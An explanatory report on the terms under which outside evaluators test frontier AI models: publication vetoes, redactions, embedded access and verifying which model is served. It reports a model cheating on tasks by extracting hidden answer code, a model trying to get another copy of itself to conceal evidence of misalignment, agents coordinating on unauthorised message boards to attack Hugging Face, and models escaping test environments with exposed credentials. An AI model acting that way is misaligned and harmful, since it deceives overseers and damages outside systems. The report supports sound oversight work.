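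The two wordings differ most on the released model. Under the supplier wording, the evaluator still needs approval to publish the 95% figure because it is work product, even though the model is now public. The researcher wording lets the evaluator publish it. An evaluator bound by the supplier wording could probably avoid the restriction by rerunning the test from an ordinary account after launch. The second test would take time and money, and would have to follow OpenAI's public terms, including the ban on bypassing safeguards.

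The evaluator can't repeat the test of the helpful-only version in this way, because ordinary customers can't use it. Waiting two years would also make the finding much less useful. METR published its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months apart, so few people might still be using the tested model after two years. OpenAI can release such a finding sooner in a system card, as it did after asking biology experts to try helpful-only models for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. There is good reason to keep the details of a dangerous procedure secret, but much less reason to hide that the model can explain it.

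Both wordings protect the contents of the confidential file. If the evaluator tried to publish only the conclusion that the 98% is too high, that conclusion would still be work product under the supplier wording and need approval. Under the researcher wording, the evaluator could argue that the conclusion reveals nothing from the file. OpenAI could answer that the conclusion came from a confidential document, so the exemption for results from a public version doesn't apply.

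An outsider could measure the 95% after launch, but probably couldn't discover the missing prompts without OpenAI's file. OpenAI therefore has the most control over a finding that would directly undermine its published figure.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI is unusual in publishing contract wording, but several developers have described their terms in surveys. For its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies which publication arrangements applied to outside tests before a release, and allowed them to select more than one.

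| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No approval for independent tests of the released model; review of pre-release findings; OpenAI's own excerpts and summaries | The same, and some findings remain internal |
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction; Anthropic's own summary | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own summary | The same |
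| xAI | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction | No response |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after release | No outside testing before release |
| Meta | No response | Outside testing, but no answer about publication |

Google's answer gives evaluators the least freedom to publish. Google's outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the only arrangement it selected was a summary written by Google, which has the final say over what goes into its model cards and technical reports. Google selected none of the options that would let evaluators publish, but this doesn't prove that its contracts forbid them to.

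OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, but it shows evaluators its summaries first so they can check the facts. OpenAI explained its additional answer in 2026 by pointing out that some evaluators, including government institutes in some of their tests, prefer not to publish their full findings. The developer is therefore not always the one who decides to keep a report secret.

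Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most generous answer in the December 2025 survey but reported no outside testing in the next edition. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, the company, then called Zhipu AI, had selected four arrangements for tests it "intended" to commission. One was a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report in the model card without redactions. No company selected that option in December 2025 or July 2026.

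The survey doesn't show who has an approval right, because its option "after company review/possible redaction" could mean either a veto or a power to remove a few passages. OpenAI selected this option, although its published wording requires written approval. Anthropic also selected it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could stop a whole report. The answers are also the companies' own descriptions of their contracts. Only five of the nine companies completed the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

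### OpenAI reviews METR's reports

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) carry much the same note on its independence. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but not approve its conclusions about risk. It writes that it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic.

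METR also warns that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore asks the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI describes the review a little more broadly than METR does, as covering factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Correcting errors is useful, but a company and its evaluator can disagree about the facts.

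Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. This list is more informative than a general statement that redactions were minor, but readers still have to trust METR's view that the missing text didn't matter because they can't compare the two versions.

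In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an upper limit on the length of task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's models could complete with a 50% success rate by April 2026. It calculated about 13 hours and 25 minutes, assuming that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. METR then chose a more cautious limit of 20 hours. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in that limit, but the published report gives only the general subject of the information.

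OpenAI gave METR assurances, such as that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published summaries of these assurances and said it had not verified them. Readers can see which parts of the argument depend on OpenAI's word, but they can't check those parts. Without the NDA, METR might not have received the assurances.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report is the best evidence that OpenAI lets METR publish unflattering results. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range that its tests can measure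 reliably. METR also reported that OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Still, the report's main conclusions were favourable to OpenAI. METR didn't think the model could fully automate AI research, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the bad behaviour. None of these three reports called a model too dangerous to release, which would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

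### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated different terms for its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on the agreements. The assessment concerned the AI agents that the companies used internally, so it wasn't tied to the launch of any one model. METR describes the following process:

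1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details redacted or made anonymous. Until it approved any disclosure, it could leave the pilot without the public being told.
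4. METR wrote the public report. After showing the companies a draft, it made minor edits in response to their comments, but didn't need their approval.

METR thus controlled its conclusions, though the companies controlled the release of their own secrets. It reached the unflattering conclusion that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let it put an upper limit on this risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote that account for its supporters, but it is consistent with the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, in which METR had to assume that OpenAI's assurances were true.

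The option to leave silently probably made it easier to recruit companies that had no duty to take part. It also makes the public report harder to interpret, because a company could have withdrawn after receiving a damaging private report. The public report covers the four companies that stayed, and readers can't tell whether any others joined and then left.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and did not tell readers where. Its general statement on redactions covers only information that was important to its conclusions.

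METR's wish for good working relationships affected the silent exit and the redactions, and in some cases it also led METR to leave out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor might cut such a claim about any company. Leaving it out would be a sign of bias only if METR had kept equally weak flattering claims, and METR doesn't discuss whether it did.

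METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which is probably a bigger loss to readers. A regulator would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and METR could perhaps have ranked them without revealing how their systems worked. But a company that expected to come last would have had a strong reason to use the silent exit.

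METR carried out a second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Whether an unused veto does any harm

METR itself supports some review by developers. It thinks they should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and calls it very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental disclosures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the raw chain of thought, information about internal incidents and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. It would probably have shared less if it couldn't check the report before publication.

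A developer can review a report before publication and leave the criticism in. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI trained it further to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, and showed outside assessors the method. The assessors recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge the disagreement.

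The need to protect secrets only justifies a right to redact. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, METR got more direct access to non-public information than in its earlier evaluations, although the companies had no right to approve the public report. This is good evidence that developers will share a great deal without a veto over conclusions. It isn't conclusive, because a company that disliked its private report could still leave the pilot, which gave it a kind of veto over its own part.

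A developer's right to approve publication can affect a report even if the developer never refuses anything. An evaluator who knows that a refusal could waste weeks of work may soften a sentence before the developer sees the draft. METR could then truthfully report that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions, even if METR had softened some of them before sending the draft.

There is no direct evidence that METR softened its reports on OpenAI's models to get them approved for publication. The closest evidence is the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR held back some unflattering claims even though no company could veto publication. Removing a company's right to approve publication would therefore solve only part of the problem.

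The public might also never learn that a developer had vetoed publication. OpenAI's broader supplier wording would make both the blocked findings and the terms that allowed OpenAI to block them confidential. A lack of complaints from evaluators is therefore weak evidence that developers approve everything.

OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by putting its informal understanding with METR into the contract. If its staff already check only for confidential information, a clause limiting them to that would take away only OpenAI's power to block conclusions it dislikes. METR reports no case in which OpenAI used that power against it.

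## Terms for evaluators working inside the companies

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside the company, so as well as publication, their contracts have to cover whose computers they use, which employees they may question and how long they can stay.

Anthropic had allowed a similar arrangement by March 2026, when METR (2026) described an attempt to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Anthropic gave METR substantial access to internal systems, and its staff answered questions throughout. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received a copy, which had redactions.

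### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI tried a similar arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

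OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the redactions on their own authority. If the summary doesn't mention something, a reader therefore can't tell whether the researchers found nothing or OpenAI removed it.

METR and Redwood said they hadn't designed the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That limit is reasonable for a first trial, especially since a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help someone do it. But the terms left the public relying on OpenAI's word about the repairs. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't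 verified this. They had also tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. A right to retest would have addressed both problems without revealing any secrets.

METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

While the pilot was running, the same two organisations began another investigation at OpenAI on quite different terms. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, which runs the model repository. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let the investigators see and how this affected their conclusions.

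On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they had hidden what they did, and how they had worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope.

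OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The report could therefore explain the attack on Hugging Face in great detail, but not how unusual it was.

OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

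The extra visits improved the report a good deal. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. A report written after the planned two days could have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

Wijk and colleagues could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and, it said, closed to its own researchers as well, so they couldn't run new tests on the model and could only read what it had already done.

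The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 of free API use. By the last visit it had also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this technical help, permission to read 1,300 transcripts in a few days would have been of very little use.

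The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The two sides agreed on wording to mark the redactions, and the first page of the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted. According to one note, OpenAI cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning to thirty, although the private report had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can distinguish them from the original words.

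OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had written that the company's review of its earlier reports on OpenAI's models hadn't changed their tone. The investigators also admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

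### Promises in September

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made larger promises soon after the Hugging Face attack made outside evaluation a public issue. Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days.

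In late September, President Trump and AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia among the signatories. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters pointed out that it doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews. A company could keep the pledge by hiring an evaluator that saw very little and published nothing.

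### What the companies asked for in October

In the negotiations that followed, the companies sought more restrictive terms than the speeches had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position had shifted in its talks with some evaluators. Reuters' sources are anonymous, but it had also seen a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but their effect here depends on the definition of "confidential", which in OpenAI's broader supplier wording covers everything the evaluator produces.

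Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That description fits the Hugging Face investigation, but not METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve, or the monitoring pilot, whose authors couldn't disclose redactions independently. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it now preferred, but the practice wasn't standard in the summer of 2026.

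Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With a new firm, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firm learned how Anthropic's models work and the two built a relationship.

New evaluators are more likely to misunderstand a developer's systems, so it makes sense for Anthropic to comment on their drafts. A right to approve the drafts is harder to justify, because it gives Anthropic the most control over evaluators who have not yet shown the public that they are independent. Those evaluators also know that a first report that goes smoothly may lead to better terms.

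### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under the September pledge. NPR reported that the team would have employee-like access. But that month Anthropic said the details of what evaluators could see and how they would report were still under discussion. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can block Faculty's first reports.

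Accenture also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. In their September letter, the evaluators asked that embedded organisations do no other significant business with the developer, so Accenture would probably fail the letter's first condition. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports.

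METR, which now has similar access at Anthropic, has no consulting contract to protect, but it has disclosed other ties to AI companies. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. In a field of a few dozen organisations, most qualified evaluators will know somebody at the company they are evaluating. Disclosure is a reasonable way to handle these relationships, but a parent company's commercial deal is easier to avoid.

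### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October, while the negotiations continued, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

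The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

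Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Either way, an OpenAI employee asked to help an evaluator now has good reason to be careful. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to volunteer that a dataset is incomplete or that another team has better records. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides, and OpenAI's next agreements contained some, though they are restrictive.

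### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the task, OpenAI would give the evaluators access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and let them talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

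| Evaluator | What it examines | Main access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
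| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation, approved staff | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

METR's agreement covers one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is an improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, which had a fixed list of questions. Checkpoints also let METR experiment on the model instead of only reading transcripts. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two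 have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. This would be valuable because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

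Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, and expects them to use the findings to improve safety. thezvi mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same way as the other three.

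### Apollo's terms beside the summer's

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with OpenAI's two exercises in the summer.

| | Monitoring pilot | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code and documentation | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Relevant code, data, training runs and model checkpoints |
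| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Nine researchers | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Place and devices | On site, accompanied, on OpenAI's devices | On site | Inside OpenAI |
| People and duration | Two people, three weeks | Three people, six days | Six people, four months |
| What OpenAI can redact | Sensitive information | Anything non-public, except the outline of scope and terms | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
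| Disclosing redactions | Not independently | In wording agreed with OpenAI, with an overall statement | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions |

The biggest change is in how much time evaluators get. Six people working for four months come to roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face team. Outside evaluators still get far less. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release and received four.

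Apollo's rules on redaction are also better than the pilot's. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but has agreed that an unfavourable finding alone isn't a sufficient reason. Apollo can also describe its terms and their limits publicly, which it regards as essential, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI's broader supplier wording would have made the terms themselves confidential.

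OpenAI has more freedom to limit what Apollo sees in the first place. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold data merely because the data might look bad. But Apollo would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because Apollo can't inspect the withheld material to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

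### What employees say to Apollo

Apollo can talk only to employees on a list that OpenAI approves, though it can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee therefore can't raise a concern quietly through this channel.

Apollo can't use information from discussions with OpenAI employees in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

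Suppose an engineer on the list tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and Apollo couldn't get the records, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant to monitoring, but couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

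There are good reasons for this rule. Employees misremember things and repeat rumours about other teams, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark doesn't. The rule does little harm when documents can settle the question, but much more when the only evidence is what somebody saw, or when OpenAI can withhold the relevant records. Apollo's right to disclose refusals is a partial remedy, since readers could learn something from several refusals on one subject.

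This rule would affect statements like one in the Hugging Face report, where Wijk and colleagues wrote that several researchers had told them the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed an attestation or other evidence before publishing that. Either would have been easy to get because OpenAI had described the message boards in a public talk. A similar remark about something OpenAI had never mentioned in public would be harder to publish.

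### Findings about unreleased models

Transluce can test some unreleased models but can't publish results about internal-only models. This may not matter much for its main task, because it can report that a test fails to detect some kind of deception without naming the model that revealed the problem.

The restriction would be far more serious in an incident investigation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended for production. Under Transluce's restriction, the investigators could have told the public about GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the attack but very little about the rest. OpenAI instead let them describe the research model's behaviour and removed some details of its training. There is no obvious reason why the same compromise wouldn't work for Transluce.

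### How far this is employee-like access

The three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. Korbak objected that the evaluators had been engaged for specific jobs, and called the September pledge an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

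Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could use the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

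OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that the evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally.

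These are fair points about a pilot, but they don't address the complaint about the pledge. OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to decide whether evaluators could read Slack. The lack of standards is a better defence of its detailed rules on devices and redaction, which somebody has to work out by trial and error.

"Employee-like" is also vague. Most employees can't see everything in a large company, and OpenAI said that even its own researchers couldn't use the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR proposed a more useful standard in October, that outside experimenters should ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". An employee studying deception in a training run could presumably ask colleagues in other teams about it and search their messages. By that standard, Apollo has much of the relevant data but too little contact with people. Apollo wants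 employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

Some of the summer's measures, such as keeping devices on site, directly address the risk of leaks. Vetting staff conversations is less convincing as a protection, because Apollo's six researchers will already see training data and code, which would be much more useful to a rival than most of what an engineer could tell them in an interview.

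### Containing a dangerous test

Evaluators who receive models with lowered safeguards also take on some responsibility for what those models do. Two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August, showed that a test can reach real systems.

UK AISI had given agents internet access to download tools while attacking a simulated network, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In 19 cases a model went beyond the test, and two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The instructions listed which networks were off limits, but not what the agents could do on the open internet. UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

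The other test, by the security firm Irregular, was meant to run without internet access, but the firm had misconfigured the environment. The name of an invented target also happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused its evaluations. The same environment had also produced incidents with other companies' models, so one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers.

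The review that OpenAI announced after these incidents suggests what duties evaluators can expect. They would have to isolate and monitor a test, stop it under agreed conditions, protect any credentials, and agree with OpenAI beforehand on the scope and level of risk. OpenAI also wants clearer procedures for reporting incidents, which is understandable given that UK AISI took six days to notify it.

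Most of these duties are sensible, and the two incidents suggest how to make them specific. A contract could require the evaluator to check that no invented target shares a name with a real site, list the outside services the model may use, and report an escape within a day. But to meet these duties, a university team that wants a helpful-only model for a hacking test may need security staff it can't afford, and a developer could use the same requirements to turn away a critic.

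An embedded evaluation can run on the developer's own systems, so the developer has to do more of the work of containing the model. Experiments under OpenAI's November agreement with METR are subject to agreed safety arrangements. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test OpenAI was running itself, so an evaluator working inside a company still has to ask how well the company contains its models.

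## What may be checked and shared: documentation, outputs and test sets

An evaluator inside a company can compare a document with the records behind it. Most readers of a system card have only the card and, if they open an account, the public service. To test the documentation, they have to find out whether a stated result is true, whether it describes the model the company now serves, and whether anything the company left out would change the conclusion.

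A document can pass one of these checks and fail another. A developer that reports a 98% refusal rate may have counted correctly but loosened its filters since, so the figure no longer describes the current service. Or it may have dropped the hardest prompts before counting, which a tester could discover only from the developer's own records.

### From the system card to the model being served

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for the link between a published test and the model that customers use. The chain is complete only if a document names a unique version, customers can still access that version, and the method is clear enough for an outsider to repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall examined the latest public safety document from each of nine providers and found no complete chain.

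The providers test their models, and seven of the nine publish safety measurements. Six compare each version with earlier ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long.

Anthropic is the only one to name the exact version it evaluated. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has referred to a fixed version. According to the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final release. Abraham and Bucknall still treat this as a partial success. Some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but a customer who repeats the test will probably get a lower score and won't know why.

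An API reply may include a dated version name, but the provider supplies that name. An outsider cannot confirm, for any of the nine providers, that the weights, hidden instructions and filters behind the reply are the ones the provider tested.

Even a detailed model card can leave out information an auditor needs. OpenAI's forty-page GPT-5 card gives safety scores by category for several variants, but not the dated API versions behind them. OpenAI's usage policies also apply to the whole service, so an auditor who gets a different score can't tell which edition of the rules the tested model was meant to enforce. If OpenAI has since allowed some category of request, a lower refusal rate might be deliberate.

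Seven of the providers run both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot is running. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells access to the same GPT-5 models as OpenAI's own API, but adds a content filter, on by default, that OpenAI's API doesn't have. Two testers could therefore report quite different refusal rates under the same model name, and both be accurate.

The scorecard measures what providers disclose, so a provider with a poor score may still keep excellent internal records. The finding of zero out of nine looks fairly solid, however, because wherever every provider failed a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and programming references for a counterexample.

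### Terms that would close the gap

Most of the missing links need only a sentence in a system card or a promise in the terms of service.

| What a tester can't tell now | Term that would help |
|---|---|
| Which version produced the card's figures | The card gives the name of a fixed version that customers can call |
| Whether anything has changed behind that name | The developer keeps the weights fixed and logs each change to filters, hidden instructions or routing |
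| Whether the version will last long enough to test | The developer keeps it available for a minimum period after publishing the card |
| Whether the chatbot uses the same version | The chatbot displays its version |
| Whether the server is really running it | The developer supplies a cryptographic proof, or lets an auditor inspect the servers |

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for logging changes. A developer would re-evaluate a model after a large change in the model's abilities or refusals, update the documentation when the model's behaviour drifted, and disclose any change to a component such as a filter. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The rule on components would help testers most, because a new filter can suddenly change a refusal rate while the weights stay the same. A developer concerned that announcing a weaker filter invites attacks could log the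 date of the change and leave out the details.

They also want regulators to create a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by auditors, academics and people working on governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial aim. The last condition could exclude firms that are paid to test models.

Some companies go further than the nine providers. Replicate, which hosts models for customers, labels each deployment with a hash (a short code calculated from its contents) and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found. Replicate's approach shows that fixed versions are practical, but a customer who can't inspect the server still has to trust that the label matches what is running.

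Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a mathematical proof to each reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. The check fails if the reply came from a different model.

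Anthropic tried FlashProve, its prototype for provable inference, on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights. Generating the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary use, so no company is likely to prove every reply, but a tester wouldn't need every reply proved. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

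The researcher who sent 5,000 prompts could then pick 100 replies at random and ask for a proof of each. Even if each reply ran to the full 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce the proofs in about a quarter of an hour, and the researcher could check them in half an hour. If the provider had secretly used another model for 5% of the replies, the researcher would detect it more than 99% of the time. The licence terms would have to require the provider to prove whichever replies the tester picked after receiving them.

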